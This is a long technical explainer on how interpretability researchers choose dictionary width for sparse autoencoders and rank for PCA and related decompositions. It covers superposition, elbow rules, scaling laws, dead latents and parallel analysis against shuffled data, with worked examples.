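# Choosing dictionary size and rank in interpretability decompositions

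## What dictionary size and rank are, and what a right choice could mean

Interpretability researchers examine a neural network's internals to work out what it computes. In a language model, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called the token's activation vector. The individual numbers rarely mean much on their own. Researchers therefore decompose the vectors by looking for a set of directions whose weighted sums approximate all the activations, hoping that each direction matches something the model represents, such as "this text is in French". They have to choose how many directions to look for. This number is called the rank in classical statistics and the dictionary size, or width, in sparse autoencoders, which are a newer tool.

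### One matrix, three ways to factor it

Run n tokens through a model, record the d numbers that one layer produces for each, and stack the results. This gives the activation matrix X, with n rows and d columns. In GPT-2 Small, d is 768; in larger models it runs to several thousand. The decompositions all take the same form:

X ≈ ZD

D is the dictionary, with one direction per row. Z holds the codes, which are the amounts of each direction that go into each token. The methods differ in the constraints they place on Z and D, and in which choices they leave to the analyst.

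Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from each column of X and finds the k perpendicular directions that leave the smallest total squared error. The usual way to compute them is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which sorts directions by how much of the variation they account for; PCA keeps the top k. The analyst sets k, the rank, which cannot exceed d. Changing k later is easy because the first ten components are the same whether the analyst keeps ten or fifty. But the error never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero by k = d, so the fit to the data in hand gives no reason to choose a k below the maximum.

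Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) applies when X has no negative entries, as with the outputs of neurons that cut off at zero. It allows no negative entries in Z or D either, so components cannot cancel each other. The analyst again sets k, but before fitting, and refitting with one more component can change all the others. In *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, Owen and Perry (2009) judged both methods by how close the low-rank estimate comes to the noise-free signal.

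A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to copy activations through a wide layer in which few units are active at once. For one activation vector x, a row of X, it computes

z = σ(xE + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = zD + c  (decoder)

where E is a d-by-m matrix, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each of the m entries of z, together with its row of D, is a latent. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the paper on a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, use that word to keep learned directions apart from the features that the model itself may hold. The basic training loss in their paper is

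‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is λ times the number of nonzero entries of z. The average of that number over many tokens is L0.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to impose sparsity. An older loss penalizes the sum of the absolute values in z, and the TopK design keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Either way, the analyst sets the width m and a sparsity level, through λ, K or a target L0. The ratio m/d is the expansion factor, and a dictionary with m greater than d is overcomplete. Unlike k in PCA, m has no mathematical upper limit.

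### Superposition

The argument for an overcomplete dictionary rests on superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which a single dimension stores two features, each either on (1) or off (0), as h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, the first feature is on, and if h is −1, the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, reading h this way recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

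Three features can fit in a plane in the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, projecting onto its own direction gives t and projecting onto each of the other two gives −t/2. Setting negative values to zero then recovers the features exactly. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel, so no readout can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

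Storing features in superposition works to the extent that they rarely occur together, which is why SAEs pair a large dictionary size m with a low L0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the hope that, if only a few features are active on each token, a long code can describe the activation while most of its entries stay at zero. Superposition is a reason for m to exceed the activation dimension d, but it is unclear by how much, because nobody knows how many features a trained network has.

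### Three meanings of the right number

"The right number of components" can mean the number of features that generated the data (the generating count), the number that best predicts unseen data (the predictive count), or the number that best serves some purpose (the task count). People easily confuse these counts, which can differ even in a toy case.

Suppose three features generate the activations, each along its own axis, with average squared strengths of 9, 4 and 0.5. Every reading also contains independent noise of variance 1 along each axis. An analyst keeps the readings along the strongest axes, sets the rest to zero, and uses the result to predict a second, independently noisy reading of the same tokens. Keeping an axis costs 1, the noise in the original reading. Dropping it costs the squared strength of the feature that lived there. (The noise in the second reading adds the same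 amount whatever the analyst does, so the table leaves it out.)

| Axes kept | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 |

The generating count is three and the predictive count is two. Someone who only wants to detect the strongest feature needs one, while someone worried about the weakest needs all three, even though keeping that feature makes the overall prediction worse.

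In the toy case, the analyst already knows the axes. With real data the directions must be estimated too, so a component has to be stronger to be worth including. Owen and Wang (2015), in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, sort factors (their word for components) by strength. Some are too weak to detect. Others are detectable, but the data determine their directions so poorly that including them makes the estimate of the signal worse. Owen and Wang call these "harmful". Factors improve the estimate only above a higher threshold. Owen and Wang say explicitly that they want the number of factors that best recovers the signal, not the true number. They also warn that the strongest factors can be uninteresting. In daily stock returns, for example, the strongest factor may be the movement of the whole market, which is already well known.

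Network activations contain no measurement error in the ordinary sense, so unmodelled variation has to serve as the noise. How well the statistical results apply depends on how closely that variation resembles noise.

More fundamentally, the data may not determine the generating count. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example with an observation that takes two values, u and v, equally often. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one always producing u and the other always producing v. Another is that a common concept, present three-quarters of the time, produces u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a rarer concept, present the remaining quarter of the time, always produces v. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but seeing v identifies the concept with certainty under the first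 and leaves even odds between the two concepts under the second. A single concept that produces u or v at random fits just as well, so the data don't determine even the number of concepts. Researchers set the generating count in synthetic data and can check an answer against it, but in a trained network it exists only relative to assumptions about what a feature is and how features combine.

In practice, the purpose of a decomposition often determines its size or rank, including outside AI. *Principled distillation of UK Biobank phenotype data reveals underlying structure*, a factor analysis of health and lifestyle data on 33,860 people, tried three conventional rules for choosing the number of factors. A plot of the eigenvalues suggested 30 to 50 factors, a comparison with simulated data suggested 177, and counting the eigenvalues above one gave 253. The paper relied mainly on the plot because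 its goal was to find large-scale structure.

The SAE dictionary size that works best for a task can depend on the model as well as the task. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four language models facts about fictional authors, then tried to make them forget one author at a time by damping the latents most specific to that author. They scored each attempt by selectivity, which is the damage to what the model should forget divided by the damage to what it should keep. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 64,000 raised average selectivity from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 in Llama 3.2 1B, but lowered it slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.34 to 2.03. The team held the sparsity penalty fixed rather than L0, the number of active latents, so L0 may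 have changed with dictionary size and could account for some of the effect.

Some other measures barely change with width. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire of the interpretability company Goodfire, reports tests at one layer of Gemma-2-2b with widths from 32,768 to 524,288. Classifiers built on the latents did about equally well at every width, with differences too small for the benchmark to resolve. But reconstruction of unusually large activations, which were excluded from training, got much worse as width increased. At full numerical precision, the error on these activations was 2.8 times the error on ordinary tokens with 32,768 latents, and 17 times with 131,072. Whether a wider dictionary is better, equal or worse therefore depends on the measure.

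Leask and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and concluded that "the choice of dictionary size is subjective". That conclusion is fair if the right size means one that matches the generating count, but it goes too far for a task with a measurable score, where one width can clearly outperform another.

### The widths people actually use

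Recent releases mostly set dictionary size, or width, by convention. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at the same four widths for every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, instead sets width to 16 times the model's hidden size d.

| Release | Widths | L0 | Relation to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues, four layers per model | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50, 150 | Same widths for all sizes |
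| *Qwen-Scope*, dense models | 32K, 64K, 80K | 50, 100 | 16 × d |
| *Qwen-Scope*, mixture-of-experts models | 32K, 128K | 50 at 32K, 100 at 128K | 16 × d and 64 × d |

Nearly all of these sizes are powers of two. For instance, 64k is 65,536. The exception, 80K, is 16 times a hidden size of 5,120. Powers of two suit the hardware, and nobody supposes that a model holds exactly 65,536 features.

Developers give only brief reasons for the dictionary sizes they choose. The Qwen team added the 128K dictionaries for its mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of their weights, to capture finer-grained structure. Those dictionaries also have twice the L0 of the narrower ones, so a user who compares the two cannot tell whether width or L0 caused a difference. In *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the model card for one group of the Gemma SAEs, Google's developers generally recommend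 64k or 256k and suggest browsing the latents at each width to get a feel for them. McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstruct activations better with little loss in interpretability scores, which supports using wider SAEs but not any particular width. According to the Goodfire post, dictionary size is "capped by GPU memory", and the post's main result is a way to train 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU.

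Researchers occasionally choose a small dictionary after sweeping over sizes. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, trained SAEs on 50,000 gradients for one concept, "Monster", with 32 latents active per input. As the width increased from 2,048 to 65,536, the number of latents that were ever active rose from 1,497 to 9,228, but their share of the dictionary fell from 73% to 14%. The researchers saw the unused latents as waste and chose the smallest width. The count of active latents never levelled off, though, which can also be read as evidence that the number of directions the method found depended on the size of the dictionary.

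### Two ways to be wrong

A poor choice of size can produce two kinds of error, spurious latents and missing features. A spurious latent comes from noise or from the tool's own objective and matches no feature in the model. A missing feature is one that the model represents but no latent tracks.

The SAE loss could produce a spurious latent even without noise. Suppose a model represents "French" and "legal text" as two independent features. On a French contract, an SAE with one latent for each activates both, and the loss penalizes both activations. If the dictionary has room, the SAE can add a latent for "French legal text" and activate only that one, with the same reconstruction. The new latent looks interpretable, but the model doesn't represent French legal text as a single feature. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs learn such compositions in toy models, and list as an open problem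 how often this happens in real ones. They also take it as known that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and ask how much is missing and how much it matters in practice.

Both errors matter most to an auditor, who inspects a model for dangerous or hidden properties and typically works with a dictionary whose size someone else chose. The auditor may find a latent that seems to track deception but is an artefact of a dictionary that is too large, or may find no such latent only because the dictionary was too small to have one. The question is how often an arbitrary choice of m or k leads to either mistake, and whether any available rule for choosing them would prevent it.

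## Elbows, variance cutoffs and scaling curves

The oldest rules for choosing a rank use the eigenvalues from PCA. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along one component. In 1966 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed sorting the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and plotting them against component number. The result is called a scree plot, after the word for the rubble at the foot of a cliff.

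### Three ways to read the eigenvalues

The elbow rule keeps the components to the left of the point where the steep part of the scree plot levels off. A variance cutoff keeps components, from the largest eigenvalue down, until their eigenvalues add up to a fixed share of the total variance, often 90%. The Kaiser rule rescales every column of the data to variance 1, then keeps each component with an eigenvalue above 1. The reasoning is that a component worth keeping should account for more variance than a single original column.

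Suppose a data set with ten rescaled columns has these eigenvalues:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Running share | 36% | 57% | 68% | 76% | 82% | 87% | 91% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

The curve levels off at the third component, so the elbow rule keeps two. The Kaiser rule keeps three and the 90% cutoff keeps seven. The UK Biobank analysis also got different counts from different rules.

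All three rules also return an answer when the data contain only noise. For two columns of independent noise, each rescaled to variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, where r is the sample correlation between the columns. The true correlation is zero, but the sample correlation almost never is (with 100 rows it is typically around 0.1 in size), so one eigenvalue is larger than the other and the plot slopes down. More columns make the slope steeper, because PCA has more directions in which to find unusually high variance that arose by chance. For pure noise with 768 columns, the width of GPT-2 Small's activations, and 7,680 rows, the eigenvalues run from about 1.7 down to about 0.5.

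The Kaiser rule, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, works badly here. The eigenvalues of rescaled data always average 1, so the rule keeps at least one component unless all the eigenvalues are equal. In the 768-column example, it keeps nearly half of the components, while the 90% variance cutoff keeps more than 600.

A variance cutoff can also keep too few components. If one component carries 95% of the variance, a 90% cutoff keeps only that component and discards everything else, however meaningful. This is a danger with language models. In *The Geometric Wall*, a study of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found that a few unusually large activations in each layer could distort averages over all tokens, so they trimmed them before measuring anything.

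The elbow at least depends on the shape of the data, and it is sometimes near the rank with the lowest error. But *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) shows that a small change to a simulation can produce a more pronounced elbow at the wrong rank.

### Elbows that come from the range of the plot

An elbow can also appear in a curve that has no special point. Suppose the loss is c/m, where c is a constant, and an analyst tries every size m from 1 to M. A common way to locate the elbow is to draw a straight line (the chord) between the two ends of the curve and pick the point on the curve farthest from it.

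The chord runs from (1, c) to (M, c/M), so its slope is

(c/M − c) / (M − 1) = −c/M

The point on the curve c/m farthest from the chord is where the curve runs parallel to it. The curve's slope at m is −c/m², and setting this equal to the chord's slope, −c/M, gives m = √M. A sweep up to 100 therefore puts the elbow at 10, and a sweep up to 10,000 puts it at 100. Since c drops out, the elbow depends only on where the sweep ends. On log-log axes the same curve is a straight line with no elbow, since log(c/m) = log c − log m. Replotting on log-log axes is a quick check on any elbow.

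This happens with real elbow detectors. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, tested several on k-means, which groups data points around k centres and measures error as the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. This error falls as k grows even when the data have no clusters. On structureless two-dimensional data, it falls roughly as 1/k, the curve in the example above.

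In Schubert's tests, the chord rule's choices followed the range of the sweep much more closely than the data. On a toy data set with 25 clusters, it chose 8 when he tested up to 50 clusters and 10 when he tested up to 100, close to the square roots of those maximums (about 7 and 10). On uniform data with no clusters, it chose 4 with a maximum of 10 and 5 with a maximum of 25. Kneedle, a popular elbow detector that smooths and rescales the curve before measuring its distance from a diagonal, gave the same answers as the chord rule in all four cases.

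Elbow detectors work when the structure is obvious, and every one that Schubert tried found three well-separated clusters. Some of the others were stable on the harder data but wrong, including one that gave 38 clusters at both ranges. The variance ratio criterion, a 1970s formula that compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, found all 25 clusters at both ranges. But it also gave 9 and then 20 clusters on the uniform data, so even a better formula still needs to be checked against structureless data.

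*The elbow statistic* (2026) tests the elbow in the data by comparing it with elbows in reference data that have no clusters. The test reliably recovered the number of components used to generate the data, but the choice of reference data strongly affected how much additional structure counted as significant at finer and coarser scales.

### The missing knee

Researchers also looked for an elbow in the first papers on SAEs for language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on small Pythia models with different values of the sparsity penalty λ. They plotted the average number of active latents against the share of variance left unexplained, and the curve was smooth, with no "bump" or "knee". They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations into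 a sparse set of directions, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a correct dictionary could produce the same smooth curve. Suppose the true directions are perpendicular and the SAE has learned all of them. Under the absolute-value penalty that Cunningham and colleagues used, the best SAE activates only the latents whose true strength exceeds λ/2, so raising λ removes the weakest activations first. If strengths vary continuously, the number of active latents falls gradually and the error rises gradually, so the curve has no knee.

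The curve also could not have shown a right width, because only the penalty varied. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the width, interpretability scores stayed about the same, even for dictionaries with fewer latents than the activations have dimensions. The scores therefore gave no reason to prefer one size over another, although larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately.

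### Scaling laws for width

If the curve has no knee, one can describe its whole shape instead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, using TopK SAEs trained on one late layer of GPT-4. They measured normalized error, the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation.

Their first formula gives the lowest error reachable with a compute budget C, measured as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4:

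L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

The second gives the error for width m and K active latents when training runs until the error stops improving:

L(m, K) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln K ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

With K = 50, the second formula reduces to roughly

L = 1.68 m^(−0.181) + 0.19

If the formula holds, 0.19 is a floor, and no dictionary with 50 active latents gets below 19% error, whatever its width. The rest of the error shrinks by about 12% each time the width doubles, so halving it takes a dictionary about 46 times wider. Halving the reducible part of the first formula takes about 3,800 times more compute.

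Any elbow in these curves is an artifact of the range of dictionary sizes swept. For the K = 50 formula, the chord rule picks about 220,000 latents when the sweep runs from 16,384 to 1,048,576, and about 1.8 million when the sweep extends to 16.8 million.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but their curve fitted the data much better with one. One explanation they offer is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which latents can hardly compress. The floor may then reflect a property of the activations, but it is an amount of error and can't be converted into a number of features.

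Zaher and colleagues later found that the fitted values differ from layer to layer. They fitted a version of the law, without a floor, to 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The exponent on width starts high near the input, dips in the middle layers and peaks about five-sixths of the way through the network, at within about 0.03 of the 0.181 for GPT-4. They could predict much of this variation from the geometry of each layer's activations, especially the curvature of the surface they lie on. However, most layers had SAEs at only two widths, and the wider ones had different training budgets, so the exponents partly reflect how Google trained the SAEs.

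Training budget matters a great deal. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) showed this in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, using SAEs on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. They kept the average number of active latents at 32 and varied the width and the number of activations shown during training, counting repeats. The table gives the best share of variance explained in each case.

| Width | 128 million shown | 640 million shown | 1.28 billion shown |
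|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 63.9% | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| 32k | 66.1% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| 64k | 66.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| 128k | 67.3% | 71.1% | 72.0% |

The first column has an elbow at 32k because the wider dictionaries were undertrained. Doubling the width from 32k to 64k adds only 0.4 points there, but 2.2 points in the last column. At the largest budget, the number of distinct activations needed to get close to the best score roughly doubled with each doubling of width, from 20–40 million at 16k to 160–320 million at 128k.

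Koriagin and colleagues summarize 96 such runs with the law

variance explained = E − A m^(−α) − B N^(−β)

A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and N is an effective number of training activations that gives repeated ones less weight. Repeats stop helping sooner in wider dictionaries. E is the ceiling as both width and data grow without limit. Its fitted value is 76.0%, compared with 72.0% for the best dictionary they trained. They note that the ceiling depends on the model, the layer and the sparsity, among other things.

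Even a perfectly measured curve would not determine the number of features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, start with a simple model in which each feature is either present or absent and needs one latent. An SAE with m latents then learns the m most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the error from the features left out is proportional to m^(−α), which is the smooth power law researchers observe. In that model, a curve that is still falling means there are more features to find. But the same power law can arise when many latents divide up a single multi-dimensional feature, in which case a falling curve does not mean there are more features to find.

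### What a compute-optimal width answers

Scaling laws can be used to choose how wide to make a dictionary and how long to train it with a fixed amount of compute. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from its interpretability team, describes the method. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. The team varied both on a small transformer and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute.

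The law from Koriagin and colleagues shows what such an optimum depends on. Suppose every training activation is new, so that N is simply the number of activations and the compute C is proportional to mN. Substituting N = C/m and minimizing the total penalty A m^(−α) + B N^(−β) gives

best m ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If the two exponents are equal, 100 times more compute makes the optimal dictionary 10 times wider. The compute-optimal width grows without limit as the compute budget increases, even though the features of the model being studied stay the same.

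The loss can also be nearly flat around the optimum. Anthropic reports cases where halving the number of latents and training twice as long, for about the same total compute, changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. Loss alone would give little reason to choose one of these dictionary sizes over the other.

Gao and colleagues raise a more basic objection, calling training for the lowest error per unit of compute "arguably unprincipled". They argue that people use a language model for its predictions but an SAE for its latents, so low loss matters less for an SAE. A wider dictionary can also reach low error more easily, because it has more directions to choose from on each token. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by assigning each its own direction, but its latents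 would explain nothing. The Anthropic team makes a similar point more mildly, calling loss a useful proxy that may break down at sufficient scale, and advises researchers to keep inspecting the latents.

### Dead latents as a stopping rule

Some researchers stop widening a dictionary when many of its latents never activate, reasoning that the SAE has run out of features to assign to them. *ELROND* used this reasoning to choose its smallest dictionary. Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) used it more loosely in *Med-SegLens*, a study of models that outline tumours in brain scans. They trained SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as activation dimensions. The smallest had broad, hard-to-interpret latents and the largest had many more latents that never activated, so they chose the middle size.

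Latents can die for reasons unrelated to the number of features. In a TopK SAE, a latent whose activation is not among the K largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the basic loss gives it no gradient. A latent that starts with an unhelpful direction may never enter the top K, in which case training never moves it.

Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents by starting each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by live ones. Without these measures, up to 90% of latents died in an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small. With them, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. These figures don't isolate the effect of the measures because the models differ, but in tests on GPT-2 Small, the team attributed most of the reduction to the two measures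 together. Anthropic got the dead share below 1% with a different training setup. An analyst who stopped widening the SAE when dead latents became common would have chosen very different sizes for the same model before and after these changes.

A low share of dead latents doesn't show that the dictionary is small enough, either. The second loss trains dead latents to reconstruct any remaining error, which may be noise.

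A latent counted as dead may still be useful because it tracks a rare feature. Both teams count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. A feature that occurs with probability p is absent from U independent samples with probability (1 − p)^U. A latent that correctly tracks a feature found once in 100 million tokens would therefore have about a 90% chance of being counted as dead.

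## Parallel analysis against shuffled data

Parallel analysis compares the data with a null model, unlike elbows, variance cutoffs and the Kaiser rule. It measures how large the eigenvalues become when the columns of the data are independent, and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed this level.

### The procedure

John Horn introduced parallel analysis in 1965. He simulated random data with as many rows and columns as the real data and the same column variances, then kept each component whose eigenvalue was larger than the average of the corresponding simulated eigenvalues. Later users mostly replaced the average with a stricter threshold, such as the 95th percentile. In 1992 Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu shuffled the real data instead of simulating random data, and this became the standard version.

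It works with singular values, which are the square roots of the PCA eigenvalues apart from a constant factor, so either gives the same answer. For a matrix with n rows and d columns:

1. Subtract the mean from each column, compute the singular values and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Shuffle the entries of each column, using a separate random order for every column.
3. Compute and sort the singular values of the shuffled matrix.
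4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Keep the first component if its singular value is above the chosen percentile of the largest shuffled ones. If it passes, compare the second with the second-largest shuffled ones, and so on. Stop at the first failure.

A shuffled column contains the same numbers, so its mean, variance and outliers don't change. But each row now combines values from different tokens, so a high value in column 5 no longer helps predict the value in column 9, and any remaining correlation between columns is due to chance.

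*Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2019) describes a version that uses 19 shuffles and keeps a component only if it beats all of them. If the data have no structure, the real matrix is in effect a twentieth shuffle, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

### An example with six tokens

Two columns and six tokens are enough to work through the method exactly.

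| Token | Column A | Column B | Column B, shuffled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.886. When both columns are rescaled to variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1.886 and 0.114. In the shuffled data, the correlation is −0.314 and the eigenvalues are 1.314 and 0.686.

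Column B has 720 possible orders, and 24 of them (3.3%) give a correlation at least as strong as the real one, in either direction. The first eigenvalue therefore exceeds the 95th percentile of its shuffled values, which is 1.829. The second eigenvalue, 0.114, is smaller than its shuffled counterpart in 696 of the 720 orders, so the procedure keeps one component.

The test is harder to pass with fewer rows. With only five tokens and a correlation of 0.9, 10 of the 120 possible orders (8.3%) would give a correlation at least as strong, so parallel analysis would keep no components.

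### When it finds the right components

For decades people used parallel analysis because it worked well in simulations. Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, supplied a theory. He writes the data as X = S + N, where S is a low-rank signal from a few factors and N is noise. Shuffling acts on S and N separately. If the noise entries are independent, shuffling them makes no statistical difference. Shuffling the signal preserves its total sum of squares but spreads it over many directions, so no single direction stays strong. The largest singular value of the shuffled matrix is therefore close to that of the noise alone.

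Dobriban calls a factor perceptible if its singular value in the real data exceeds that noise level by a definite margin. His main theorem is that, as the data grow, parallel analysis selects every perceptible factor and none clearly below the noise level, with probability approaching one. The theorem does not cover factors close to the noise level.

The theorem requires the noise to be independent from column to column. Each factor must also affect many columns, because shuffling can't scatter a signal that sits in only one. In Dobriban's simulations, affecting 6 of 300 columns was enough. The number of columns must not be small compared with the number of rows. With 1,000 columns the method was almost always right, even with small samples, but with three columns it often failed. Finally, the factors must not be too strong.

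### How a strong component hides a weak one

Shuffling turns a strong factor into strong noise, which raises the threshold for every other component. Weaker components can then fall below it, an effect Dobriban calls shadowing.

Suppose the data has 100 columns and so many rows that chance correlations are negligible. Each column has noise of variance 1. A strong factor adds 9 to the variance of every column, and a weak factor adds 0.05 along a perpendicular direction. The eigenvalues of the real data are then 901 for the strong factor, 6 for the weak one, and 1 for each of the 98 remaining noise components. The shuffled columns are uncorrelated and each has variance 10.05, so every eigenvalue of the shuffled data is 10.05. Parallel analysis therefore rejects the weak factor because its eigenvalue is below 10.05, even though it is six times the noise variance.

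The obvious remedy is deflation, which subtracts each component from the data once it passes the threshold, then computes a new threshold from what is left.

| Component | Real eigenvalue | Bar without deflation | Bar with deflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong factor | 901 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| Weak factor | 6 | 10.05 | 1.04 |
| First noise component | 1 | 10.05 | 0.98 |

Deflation recovers the weak factor but then keeps noise components too. Each subtraction removes a little noise along with the factor, so the threshold drops just below 1 and the next noise component passes. Subtracting that component lowers the threshold again, and the procedure eventually keeps all 100 components.

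Both effects show up in practice. Dobriban simulated two factors in data with 500 rows and 300 columns. The weaker factor was strong enough to detect easily on its own, but parallel analysis started to miss it when the other was about four times as strong, and missed it consistently at about six times. By his rough formula, a factor is at risk when its share of the total factor strength falls below about 1/√n + 1/√d. This threshold is 10% for the simulated data, and the consistent failures began at a share of about 15%.

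Dobriban and Owen propose three changes to the method. Deterministic parallel analysis replaces the shuffles with a direct calculation of the noise edge from the column variances, using a general form of the Marchenko-Pastur law. It gives the same answer every time and ran 10 to 15 times faster in their tests. Shadowing remains, because the column variances still include the strong factor. Their deflated version counters this, and in the two-factor simulation it found slightly more than two factors on average, however strong the larger one was. A third version adds a stricter threshold, keeping a component only if the data determine its direction well enough for subtracting it to help.

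They tried all of them on genetic data from 1,043 people in 51 populations, with 9,730 genetic markers as columns.

| Method | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 212 |
| Deterministic | 122 |
| Deterministic, deflated | 1,042 |
| Deterministic, deflated, higher bar | 4 |

The deflated version failed to stop and kept every component, as in the 100-column example. Dobriban and Owen consider 4 the most believable answer, but a cautious one, because plots of at least the first eight components show clear clusters of people. Nobody knows the true number, but an analyst who reports using "parallel analysis" without naming the version could have kept anywhere from 4 to 1,042 components on the same data.

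Dobriban and Owen also suggest an optional safety margin, such as requiring a singular value to exceed the bar by 5%. That would have stopped the runaway in the 100-column example, where the first noise component exceeds the bar by only about 1%. However, the analyst must also choose the size of the margin.

### Heavy tails

Dobriban's theorem also assumes that extreme values in the noise are rare. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, tests parallel analysis when they aren't, and proposes a version called Rank PA. It replaces each entry with its rank within its column, then runs ordinary parallel analysis on the ranks. The largest of 2,000 values becomes 2,000, however far it exceeds the next largest.

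The table gives the share of simulations in which each method found the correct number of factors. Jha generated the data from a standard factor model, with 2,000 rows and 400 columns. The heavy-tailed noise follows Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution.

| Factors | Strengths | Noise | Ordinary | Deterministic, deflated | Rank PA |
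|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Equal, weak | Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | Equal, weak | Heavy-tailed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 12 | Equal, strong | Heavy-tailed | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 12 | Mixed, low | Normal | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 12 | Mixed, low | Heavy-tailed | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| 24 | Mixed, low | Normal | 0% | 52% | 0% |

Ordinary parallel analysis fails when the noise has heavy tails and the factors are weak. It also fails when the factors differ in strength, even if the noise is normal, as the theory of shadowing predicts. Deflation helps with mixed strengths but not with heavy tails. Rank PA works in both cases with 12 factors but fails completely with 24 factors of mixed strength. Using ranks removes the effect of extreme values, but a factor that dominates a column still largely determines the order of that column's entries, so it's not surprising that some shadowing remains.

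Rank PA also assumes continuous data, in which ties are rare. Neurons that cut off at zero produce the same value, zero, on many tokens, so their outputs don't meet this assumption.

### Uses on benchmark scores

Several groups have applied parallel analysis to AI models' test results to find out how many separate abilities the scores reflect. Here, models replace tokens and tests replace activation dimensions.

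Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks. Using Horn's version of parallel analysis, which compares the real data with simulated data, Kearns found five factors in the raw scores. Kearns then removed the part of each score that the model's size predicted. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and the eigenvalue of a sixth factor was marginally above its simulated counterpart. Kearns kept five factors for the rest of the study, partly because only some of the later statistical models adjusted for size. The number of factors that passed the test therefore depended on whether the scores were first adjusted for size, and the borderline sixth factor left room for judgement.

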